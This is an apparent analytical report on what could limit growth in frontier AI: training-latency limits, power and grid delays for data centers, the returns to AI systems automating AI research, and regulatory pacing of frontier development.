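Developers are putting more chips in one place. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier 2026) reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record has therefore grown about 3.3-fold a year, faster than chip sales.

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. In 2024, Epoch AI projected a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That run would need about 10 million H100-equivalents for 300 days if the chips averaged 40% of their top speed with 8-bit numbers. The industry could probably make that many chips, but they would also have to work together efficiently.

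Training is a long series of updates to the model's parameters. In each update, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers in order, then work backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. Finally, they combine their results and change the parameters. The next update starts from the new parameters, so it can't begin until this one is finished.

The chips have to exchange results at several points in every update. Each exchange takes some minimum time, called latency, however little data it involves. The length of a run is therefore roughly

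T = N × (W / n + d)

N is the number of updates, W is the time one chip would need to do the calculation for one update, n is the number of chips, and d is the communication delay. Adding chips reduces W / n but not d.

Suppose a training run has a million updates, each requiring 10,000 seconds of work for a single chip plus a fixed delay of 0.1 seconds. The run would take 12.7 days with 10,000 chips, 2.3 days with 100,000, and 1.3 days with a million. No number of chips could finish it in less than 1.2 days, because the delays alone take that long.

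Developers mostly want bigger runs rather than shorter ones, but the same delays limit both. A bigger model usually has more layers, which raises d, and needs more text, which tends to raise N. The run can't go on for years, because better methods would make the model out of date before it was finished. The latency wall is the size of the largest run that fits into the time available.

Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the wall was between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP for the hardware of the time, or 15 to 500 times the training run it projected for 2030. If training compute grew fourfold a year after 2030, developers would reach the wall between about 2032 and 2034. Frontier models have used less training compute than the old trend implied, so a later date seems more likely.

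### Larger batches and several sites

The simplest way to push the wall back is to use larger batches. Each piece of text gives a noisy indication of how the parameters should change, and averaging over more text reduces the noise. Up to a size called the critical batch size, doubling the batch halves the number of updates needed. Beyond it, the average is already accurate, and extra text uses compute without saving many updates. How far away the wall is depends heavily on whether the critical batch size keeps growing as training runs get bigger. Faster links between chips, or networks that need fewer exchanges, would also push the wall back.

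In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model can attempt different tasks at the same time and hardly need to communicate. But a model writes each attempt one token after another, and more chips do little to speed that up. If every attempt took ten hours and each update waited for a fresh set, a 300-day run would have time for only 720 updates. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model, though these are less useful. Latency could still become a problem sooner in training for long tasks than in training on text.

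Developers can also train one model at several sites. Usually, each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch, so the sites need to exchange their proposed changes only once per update. Epoch AI thinks Google probably trained Gemini Ultra, announced in 2023, across more than one data center.

A signal in optical fiber travels 1,000 kilometers in about five milliseconds, a small delay if an update takes several seconds. The amount of data is a bigger concern than the distance. If a model has 10 trillion parameters and the change to each one takes 16 bits, a site would have to send 160 trillion bits per update. A link carrying 4 petabits (4,000 trillion bits) a second could send them in 0.04 seconds. Epoch AI considered links of 4 to 20 petabits a second to be on trend and estimated that they would support training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

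Training across sites lets a developer combine more chips than any single site has the electricity to run. It doesn't remove the latency wall, because the updates still have to happen one after another.

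## Will electricity limit the growth of compute?

Electricity limits compute if developers can't get enough of it where they want to build, or have to wait years for it. The industry measures data centers by power, the rate at which they can use electricity. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy.

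### From chips to gigawatts

The power a training cluster needs is

power = number of chips × watts per chip × overhead

Overhead covers everything else that uses electricity, such as memory, networking, cooling and losses in the wiring. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which Nvidia rates at 700 watts each. If overhead doubles that figure, the cluster drew

16,000 × 700 W × 2 = 22.4 million watts

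or about 0.02 GW. Later runs need more power because they use more compute, but two things offset part of the growth. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, and longer runs spread the same calculation over more days. So

growth of power = growth of training compute / (growth of FLOP per watt × growth of run length)

Epoch AI and EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, forecast the power needs of the largest training runs from trends in compute, chip efficiency and run length. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. FLOP per watt had been rising 40% a year for the leading AI chips and 26% for a broader set. Runs had been getting 26 to 50% longer each year, but many already lasted over 100 days, so they assumed future growth of 10 to 20% a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, FLOP per watt 1.4-fold and run length 1.15-fold, the power needed grows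 2.8-fold a year.

Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the power drawn by the largest training runs will grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, from just over 0.1 GW at the time of the forecast to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030.

The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP discussed in the previous section would need about 10 million H100s for 300 days, or 14 GW by the formula above. Chips six years newer than the H100 would cut that to 3.5 GW if FLOP per watt improved 26% a year, and to 1.9 GW if it improved 40%. Finishing in 200 days instead of 300 would take 50% more power, or 5.2 GW and 2.8 GW respectively.

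These results are around the bottom of the 4 to 16 GW range. Power demand would reach the top only if training compute grew more than fourfold a year, or if developers kept runs short by using more chips at once. Training compute has grown more slowly recently, so a figure near the bottom looks more likely.

Developers also need power for much more than their largest run. Epoch AI estimates that AI's electricity use divides about equally between training, experiments and inference. A developer that used 5 GW for training would then need about 15 GW in total.

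### What forecasters expect by 2030

In April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast that data centers would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about 3% of the world's total, up from 485 TWh in 2025 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). It expected use by AI-focused data centers to triple. The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raises the 2030 forecast to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

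In its November report, the IEA counts 120 GW of data center capacity now and expects developers to add another 120 GW by the end of the decade, including 90 GW for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The property company JLL has slightly lower figures of 103 GW now and about 200 GW in 2030, according to The National's *Will demand for data centres continue growing amid the AI boom?* (2026). Epoch AI considers more than 100 GW of AI capacity plausible by 2030, which fits well with the IEA's forecast for AI additions. It assumes that the United States will have half of that capacity.

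Capacity overstates what data centers use. Over a year, 1,000 TWh is an average draw of 114 GW, less than half of the 240 GW of capacity the IEA expects by then. Operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

The forecasts imply that compute will grow more slowly than it has been. If electricity use by AI data centers triples in five years, it grows 1.25-fold a year. If FLOP per watt also rises 26 to 40% a year, the compute in operation would grow 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's US figures, which rise from an estimated 5 GW to more than 50 GW, imply growth of at least 2- to 2.2-fold a year if that increase also takes five years. By comparison, the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year.

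The IEA's forecast also accounts for shortages of memory and advanced packaging, so it doesn't show how much electricity alone would limit growth. It may also be too low. In 2025, electricity use by AI data centers rose 50%, while the stock of AI compute tripled by Epoch AI's estimate. More efficient chips and late deliveries could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

### What delays a site

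A developer that wants grid power has to ask the utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and power plants could supply the new site when demand is highest. If they couldn't, someone has to build more lines or plants. Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies says this process is slow partly because engineers have to study so many connected parts together. He adds that US utilities lost practice during some 25 years in which demand hardly grew (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*).

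The number of applications makes the wait longer. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that planners and regulators are struggling with the volume of projects, which delays connections and other approvals. Energize's *Rising electricity demand exposes global grid investment shortfall* puts the projects stuck in grid queues worldwide at more than 2,500 GW. That count isn't limited to data centers, so it shows how crowded the queues are but not much about AI's share of them.

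Renewable power plants take one to five years to build, about as long as some very large data centers, but new transmission lines can take three to five times longer. A developer can therefore have a finished data center and a power plant ready to supply it, but no way to connect the two.

Equipment is scarce too. Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines take five, according to the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*. Turbine orders jumped 70% in 2025. Manufacturers have mostly expanded existing factories rather than build new ones, which would lose money if the boom ended. Skilled workers are also in short supply, according to research by Synergy, JLL and the Uptime Institute cited by Vincent (2026) in *Reports*, though the same research shows that construction is still speeding up.

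Many of these waits can overlap. If the grid connection takes four years and the transformers take three, a developer that applies and orders on the same day waits four years, not seven. But a developer may be unwilling to order anything without a permit, so a moratorium (a temporary ban on new projects) can add its full length to the schedule.

Local opposition has made such bans and refusals more likely. On 3 November 2026, US voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in a survey that summer 61% of adults opposed new ones in their area. A report on the property firm CBRE's market survey lists local approvals alongside power as a constraint on building (Vincent, 2026). The European Commission, by contrast, proposed a law in June 2026 that would speed up permits.

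Electricity bills are a large part of the dispute. Feng and You at Cornell University, cited by Arshad, estimate that data centers raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. The IEA, however, found no clear relationship between data-center growth and electricity prices. Both findings can be true because data centers push prices up where supply is tight, but spread the grid's fixed costs over more customers where they use spare capacity.

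### Announced, started and abandoned

Announcements are a poor guide to what developers will build. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, the planned data centers would need far more power than the whole grid now supplies at its peak, and the IEA doesn't expect all of them to go ahead. Proposed sites in Britain would also need more power than the country's present peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

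Counts of later stages are more informative, but they come from different organizations with different methods. The IEA uses satellite images to monitor 93 sites built specifically for AI. The research firm datacenterHawk tracks leases and construction, and *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reports its figures. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) describes a database of European sites that Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, spent a year compiling.

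| Stage | Amount | Who counted, and where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed in Britain | 140 sites, 50 GW | Not stated; IET |
| Planned in Europe | About 800 sites | Investigate Europe; Schmidt and Joyner |
| Leased, third quarter of 2026 | 18 GW, a record | datacenterHawk; Cawley |
| Under construction | 9.2 GW | datacenterHawk; Cawley |
| 93 AI sites, September 2026 | 17 GW | IEA, from satellite images; Asianet Newsable |
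| The same 93 sites when complete | About 50 GW | IEA estimate; Asianet Newsable |
| Likely to be late | 50–60% of projects | Forecast by Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh; Arshad |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some sites twice. Customers leased 18 GW in one quarter, compared with 9.2 GW under construction, which suggests that they are reserving much of their space before construction starts. Burke's figure is her forecast of how many projects will take longer than the one to two years that developers are counting on.

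Cancelled capacity is harder to count. A company may apply in several places for one data center, and when it drops the spare applications, gigawatts disappear from the list even though the company still builds as much. Ballot results are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a developer that loses a vote in one county can try another.

### Why power may be a cost and a delay instead of a ceiling

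Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute. The IEA expects $4 trillion of investment connected with data centers by 2030. Spread over 120 GW of new capacity, that is about $33 billion per gigawatt. By the rule of thumb used earlier for cloud companies, the owners need to earn back about 23% of that each year, or $7.7 billion. Assuming a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run a gigawatt site at full power all year costs $0.7 billion. That is about 8% of the total, so doubling the price of electricity would make compute only about 8% more expensive.

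Opening early is worth far more than saving on electricity. A buyer that pays double for electricity spends an extra $0.7 billion a year but can start earning the $7.7 billion a year sooner. Cawley reports that some customers already pay a premium for faster delivery. Companies could also afford to pay for the upgrades that anger their neighbors. In the four grids that Feng and You studied, data centers paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. The remaining $5.1 billion was little more than 1% of what the largest technology companies invested that year.

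One way to get around a slow grid is to spend money on generating power on site, usually with gas. Some US states now require data centers to bring their own supply. But on-site plants need turbines, which have some of the longest delivery times, and a plant that serves a single customer needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. The IEA calculates that on-site gas capacity has to exceed the site's demand by 30 to 70%. Fuel has also become less predictable. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that the war in the Middle East disrupted gas markets and raised generating costs in many regions.

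Flexible load may be cheaper. Grid operators have to plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a data center that agrees to use less power during those hours can often connect before the grid expands, through what the IEA calls a non-firm connection. A site that ran at half power for 50 hours a year would lose 0.3% of its annual compute. Batteries could cover some of those hours, and AI data centers need them anyway to smooth the load from their servers, which can swing by more than half of capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

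Developers can also build elsewhere. Atlanta has overtaken Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, in capacity under construction, and Abu Dhabi plans a 5 GW campus. China's ample power supply gives its companies an advantage in building data centers. Training across several sites, described in the previous section, reduces the need for a single location that can supply all the power.

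Comparing growth rates can make the grid look like a harder limit than it is. The insurance broker Howden calculates that power to US data centers has grown 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown 2%. But data centers took about 5% of that capacity in 2025. If both rates continued, their share would be about 11% in 2030, which would be a serious planning problem but would leave most of the grid to other users. Howden also calculates that data centers would need 110 GW of their own power by 2030 to keep their share at 5%. It considers this unlikely, but the share doesn't have to stay at 5%.

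### How well the workarounds have worked

Construction so far partly supports the optimists. The 93 AI sites that the IEA tracks grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, despite the queues. One of the largest, Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi, relies on its own power, and some companies have installed jet engines as generators. But these projects all found a way to get electricity, so they provide little evidence of how many others failed.

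On-site generation as a whole has been slower than its promoters hoped. In April, the IEA counted 70 GW of proposed on-site generation at data centers, of which 5.6 GW, or 8%, was under construction. The agency also reports that about a fifth of US on-site gas projects had started, counting sites where crews had only begun to clear the land. Tom's Hardware later reported about 180 GW of US projects, planned or under construction, that supply their own power. Either proposals have multiplied or the two counts cover different things.

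The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to serve data centers by 2030. If all of it went to new sites, it would supply between an eighth and a quarter of the 120 GW due by then. The grid would have to supply most of the rest. Anyone who can't wait will find little vacant capacity in existing data centers. In the main markets that CBRE surveys, only 1.4% of 10.9 GW was vacant in the first half of 2026.

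The case for treating power as a cost is therefore strong when we consider its price, but weaker when we consider how long it takes to get. A company can outbid a rival for a turbine, but the rival then waits longer, and the industry as a whole gains nothing until factories produce more turbines, which should happen eventually. The April forecast includes a possible upside after 2030, once investment has relieved some of the shortages, as one would expect if electricity were delaying AI rather than capping it.

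### What a year of delay does to compute growth

Suppose the compute in operation would grow 2.5-fold a year if every site opened on schedule. Then 55% of new capacity, the middle of Burke's range, starts arriving a year late. In the first year, compute grows

1 + 0.45 × 1.5 ≈ 1.7

times, because only 45% of the expected addition arrives. From the second year the late sites begin to open, and growth returns to 2.5-fold. Compute stays a third below its original path, but it grows as fast as before.

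Growth stays slower only while the waits keep getting longer. If each year of planned growth adds three months to the wait, four years of planned growth take five. Yearly growth then falls from 2.5-fold to 2.5^(4/5), or about 2.1-fold. A developer growing its training compute fourfold a year would slow to about threefold.

These figures somewhat overstate the loss. Unless the developer has already bought its chips, a site that opens a year late can install newer ones, which do 26 to 40% more calculation with the same electricity.

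## Can AI systems that do AI research keep progress going?

If spending slowed, developers would have fewer new chips for experiments, but AI systems might make up for some of the loss by doing more of the research. Better algorithms make AI systems cheaper to run, so a developer could run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers could find still better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much AI researchers can achieve without more compute for experiments.

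### The threshold for self-sustaining progress

The earlier equation for algorithmic progress counted only experimental compute. To add labor, replace experimental compute with research effort R, which combines researchers (human or AI) with the experiments they run:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how strongly progress responds to extra effort.

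Suppose that AI systems do all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and experiments never hold anyone up. If better methods also cut the cost of running a model, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles R. But ideas are now harder to find, so the next doubling of A takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra work, which requires

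λ / β > 1

In other words, the returns to research effort must exceed one. Suppose that λ is 1, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling of A takes eight months.

With returns of 1.25, β is 0.8. The second doubling needs 2^0.8 (1.74) times as much work as the first. Twice as many researchers share that work, so it takes 0.87 times as long, or 7.0 months. The third takes 6.1 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take just under four years.

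With returns of 0.8, β is 1.25 and the second doubling needs 2.38 times as much work as the first. The second doubling takes 9.5 months, the third takes 11.3, and ten doublings take more than 16 years. The AI researchers still help a great deal, because a fixed human staff would need 19 months for the second doubling.

In the case above the threshold, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about five years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues note that friction normally bends such growth into an S-shaped curve long before then, but nobody knows when AI research would slow in this way.

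Automating all research is therefore not enough to make progress self-sustaining. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that it might not, because returns could diminish too fast or some other input could run short.

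### Estimates of the returns

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates the returns for several kinds of software. Its best data, from the chess program Stockfish, gave returns of 0.83. *GATE* (2025), which presents Epoch AI's economic model, takes about 1.25 as typical of the 2024 study's results across different fields.

Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought, a research group, argue that the returns may well exceed one. Daniel Eth and Davidson put them between 1 and 4, counting improvements in what AI systems can do as well as savings in compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, uses a central estimate of 1.2. Their model also limits how efficient software can become, so any explosion in it eventually ends.

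Two more recent estimates concern AI models themselves. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives 1.89 for language models but calls the data behind the whole debate shaky. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives 1.07 and collects most of the other figures.

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
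| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer vision | Not given | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Reinforcement learning | Not given | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | Not given | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Linear programming | Not given | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Software in general | Not given | 1–4 |
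| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the ranges include values both above and below one. A common method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn that this probably overstates the returns substantially in computer chess.

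Estimates of the returns to research also depend on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, which is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs and efficiency have both grown threefold a year, which gives returns of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the same inputs give returns of 2.1. If it has grown 2.1-fold a year, the average that Gundlach and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023, the returns are 0.7.

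Another problem arises if some algorithms help only in large models, as the Transformer evidence suggests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon reach the limit, however clever they were. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build large models. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

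### More researchers and better researchers

The simple threshold treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need a human.

In this model, progress can sustain itself only if AI gets more work out of each chip on the tasks it can already do and also takes over the remaining tasks. Without further automation, the tasks humans still do would limit overall progress. Efficiency gains are needed too, because the developer would otherwise have to spread the same chips over more and more work as AI took on new tasks.

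Tadepalli calculates the efficiency figure of 1.07 by dividing the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency (2.5-fold) by the logarithm of the yearly growth in staff (2.4-fold). To model how AI takes over human tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. The resulting estimated returns are 3.45, far above the threshold, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

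Naam's complaint that METR's tasks are tidier than real research applies to this second figure. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days, but on OpenAI's own research tasks the horizon seems to have doubled in about seven months, which would cut the returns from 3.45 to 2.1. The returns would fall below one only if real research also contained many more long tasks than METR's set. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range for this factor, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the returns drop to 0.8.

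Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. As Tadepalli stresses, this share isn't a probability, because the ranges for the inputs reflect scattered and noisy evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of draws, which is more informative. Progress sustained itself in 85% of the draws in the top fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the bottom fifth. Better measurements of how quickly AI gets cheaper to run would therefore do more to settle whether progress can sustain itself than better measurements of what AI can do.

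### The compute bottleneck

Tadepalli's model leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle. An AI system can propose a thousand ideas in an afternoon, but finding out which ones work takes compute.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a formula such as

R = (½ E^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E is experimental compute and L is research labor, each measured relative to today's level. The weights are equal for simplicity. If ρ is negative, labor and compute are poor substitutes, so adding labor alone helps less and less.

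In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a ρ of −0.2. With the weights above, multiplying the number of researchers by ten raises research effort 2.8-fold, multiplying it by a thousand raises effort 10-fold, and multiplying it by a million raises effort 24-fold. No number of researchers could raise effort more than 32-fold, which is close to Davidson's figure of about 30. If ρ were −1, the limit would be 2-fold. A 30-fold speed-up would still be extraordinary, but it would not last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find and research effort could rise no further.

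Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the threshold:

- If labor and compute are good substitutes, returns above one are enough.
- In the borderline case where ρ is zero, the returns must exceed one divided by labor's weight. With equal weights, the threshold rises to 2.
- If they are poor substitutes, progress can sustain itself only if ideas get easier to find. In that case human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, so Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible.

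They then tried to measure how easily compute can replace labor, using the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labor with compute should buy much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, compute and labor are good substitutes.

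The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58. At that value, companies would use six times as much compute per employee if wages doubled relative to the price of compute, and a compute bottleneck looks unlikely.

But some experiments have to be close to the size of the frontier model, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of the amount of compute it had. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

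The version with near-frontier experiments seems more realistic, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which the analysis needs to measure. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If the true ratio changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong.

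People who doubt the bottleneck reply that the ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. This is a good argument against a strongly negative ρ if research depends on raw compute, but a weaker one if researchers need near-frontier experiments, because the size of those experiments has grown along with the compute.

A stronger reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They choose more promising ideas, stop failing runs early and learn more from small models. If a researcher could reliably predict a frontier result from a run one-thousandth the size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that this skill stays constant, but AI researchers might improve it.

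### Work that can't happen at the same time

Even with plenty of chips, a developer may not be able to use all its AI researchers at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design changes, then make them, then test them. AI research has similar delays, since each update in a training run has to wait for the one before.

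AI systems that do research also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. They should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy starts with the same knowledge as the others. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand humans would.

In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly better technology raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If that number rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual threshold applies, and returns above one produce an explosion. If it rises more slowly, returns below one still rule out an explosion, but with returns above one, the explosion takes longer or progress settles into ordinary exponential growth. Trammell suggests giving teams of AI agents of different sizes the same research problem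 and recording when extra agents stop helping.

AI may also help with only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI researchers make one of them almost free. The total cost falls by only about half, and further progress has to come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect partial automation to produce growth spurts, with the fastest gains where results are easy to check. AI systems might then improve quickly at programming and optimization but much more slowly at other valuable work.

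### What the 2026 evidence shows

The companies have published many figures on how much their models help with research, but almost all are self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the figures below. The figure for work led by Claude comes from Anthropic's index of research automation, published in September 2026.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from Claude, in the opinion of Anthropic staff | About 4-fold | Self-reported by staff |
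| Speed-up from AI, in the opinion of technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR survey, self-reported by workers |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat humans | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent running coding models | Up 100-fold in six months | Self-reported by OpenAI |
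| Anthropic's AI research work led by Claude | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Self-reported by Anthropic |

For its index, Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and used its own models to rate how far Claude had automated it. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude has taken over.

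OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is also self-reported, and people still set the research priorities. The claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October figures, in which its agents failed at most research tasks lasting four to eight hours. The system may do well on carefully specified tasks and poorly on others, as Naam would expect.

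None of these figures directly measures the strength of the feedback loop, but Cunningham and colleagues try to measure it roughly using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by e, about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the index. With returns of 1, each extra point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to sustain itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching models would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that condition.

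They estimate the actual gain per point by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If the speed-up has since reached fourfold, each point multiplies speed by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9%. That is well below 15%, even though they think fourfold is very likely too high. The twofold figure at the top of METR's survey gives only about 4%.

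However, the result depends heavily on the assumed returns. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year and the returns are 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point. A 9% gain would then be enough, but a 4% gain would not. The recent gain could also be larger than the average. For example, if the second doubling in the fourfold speed-up came with the last four points, the recent gain would be 19% per point.

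METR's finding that progress at Anthropic sped up after October 2025 is the best evidence that AI is already speeding up research. But it doesn't show that AI has crossed the threshold for self-sustaining progress. Adding many AI researchers can raise the rate of progress once, even if returns to research are low, and the gain then fades as ideas get harder to find. Self-sustaining progress would require the rate to keep rising without faster growth in compute or staff, and a year of data is not enough to tell whether that is happening.

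### Could AI research replace growth in compute?

The loop doesn't have to sustain itself to be useful, because chips will keep improving even if spending stops growing. Suppose compute grows 1.4-fold a year, AI systems do all the research labor, and labor and experimental compute have equal weight in the borderline case described above. Let G be the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency. The number of AI researchers then grows 1.4 × G times a year, and research effort grows by

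√(1.4 × 1.4 × G) = 1.4 × √G

With returns of 1, efficiency grows as fast as effort. If efficiency grows by a factor of G each year, effort grows by a factor of 1.4 × √G, and setting the two equal gives steady growth of 1.96-fold a year. With a fixed human staff and the same chips, efficiency would grow only 1.2-fold a year, compared with the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume for the past.

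With returns of 0.8, the AI researchers would keep efficiency growing 1.6-fold a year. With returns of 1.25, they would keep it growing 3.1-fold a year, fully restoring the old rate of algorithmic progress. If labor and compute were poor substitutes for each other, experiments would limit progress, and the long-run rate would be much lower, at 1.4-fold a year with returns of 1.

Restoring algorithmic progress would still not make up for the lost growth in training compute. For effective compute to keep growing 14-fold a year, as in the growth identity, efficiency would have to grow tenfold a year. In this calculation, that requires returns of about 1.55, and the only central estimate above that is Ho and Whitfill's for language models.

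## How much can regulation slow frontier progress?

Regulation could limit progress deliberately, whereas money, chips and electricity limit it regardless of anyone's intentions. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development by rule or agreement. The main laws and accords now in place aren't designed to do this, so the evidence on its effects comes from short company pauses and from models.

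### Which input a rule acts on

A cap on training compute forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) describes a version in which governments also move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that would undermine the cap. Once the largest runs reached the cap, more spending and better chips could no longer make them bigger, so effective compute would grow only through algorithmic progress. With the figures used at the start, it would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of 14-fold. An index that had been gaining 15 points a year would gain about 6, or fewer if some algorithmic gains appear only in larger runs.

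A limit on the share of compute used for capability research lets developers keep buying chips, but they have to use most of them for something else. The limit cuts research compute once, and research compute then grows at its old rate. A 5% limit would cut Anthropic's research and internal use, now at least 66% of its compute, about 13-fold. But if the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, its research compute would return to its old level in under two years.

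Governments could also make developers wait before using a stronger model for research. This would reduce the AI labor that contributes to the algorithmic term, without affecting compute. The wait would slow progress only slightly while AI gives researchers modest help. If AI began to speed up its own improvement, a nine-month wait would slow progress far more, because each round of the feedback loop would take at least nine months.

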